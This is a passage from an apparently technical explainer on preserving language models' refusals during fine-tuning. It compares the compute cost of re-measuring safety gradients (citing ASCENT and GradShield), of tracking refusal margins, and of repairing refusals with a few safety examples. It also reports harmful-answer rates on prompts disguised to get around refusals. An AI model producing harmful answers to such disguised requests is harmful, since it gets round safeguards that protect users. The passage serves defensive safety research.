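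The protection was also weaker on other prompts. On requests disguised to get around refusals, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 57.5 to 43.9 percent. The score on complex but harmless prompts fell from 80.5 to 67.6, so the model became less useful. Re-measuring a safety gradient keeps it accurate for the requests used to compute it but doesn't make those requests more representative.

More frequent measurements take more compute. With training batches of 20 examples, computing a safety gradient from 100 requests of similar length takes as much compute as five training steps. Doing this before every step would multiply the run's compute by six. Doing it every 16 steps, as Qi, Wang and colleagues did in ASCENT, would add about 31 percent. Using a single request, as in GradShield, would add 5 percent even if the gradient were computed at every step, but with a greater risk that the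 request isn't typical.

Measuring the refusal margins directly needs only forward passes. Doing this for the same 100 requests every 16 steps adds about 10 percent to the training compute. Unlike a fresh gradient, these measurements don't predict the effect of the next batch, but they show how the margins are changing and how many are close to zero. A developer can extrapolate the changes over the next few updates and stop the run before many refusals flip.

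Repairing a model's refusals after fine-tuning may take less compute than forecasting the damage. Guo and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to zero with 10 safety examples after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 after training on 5,000. The repair mostly preserved performance on other tasks, although one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a reading test.
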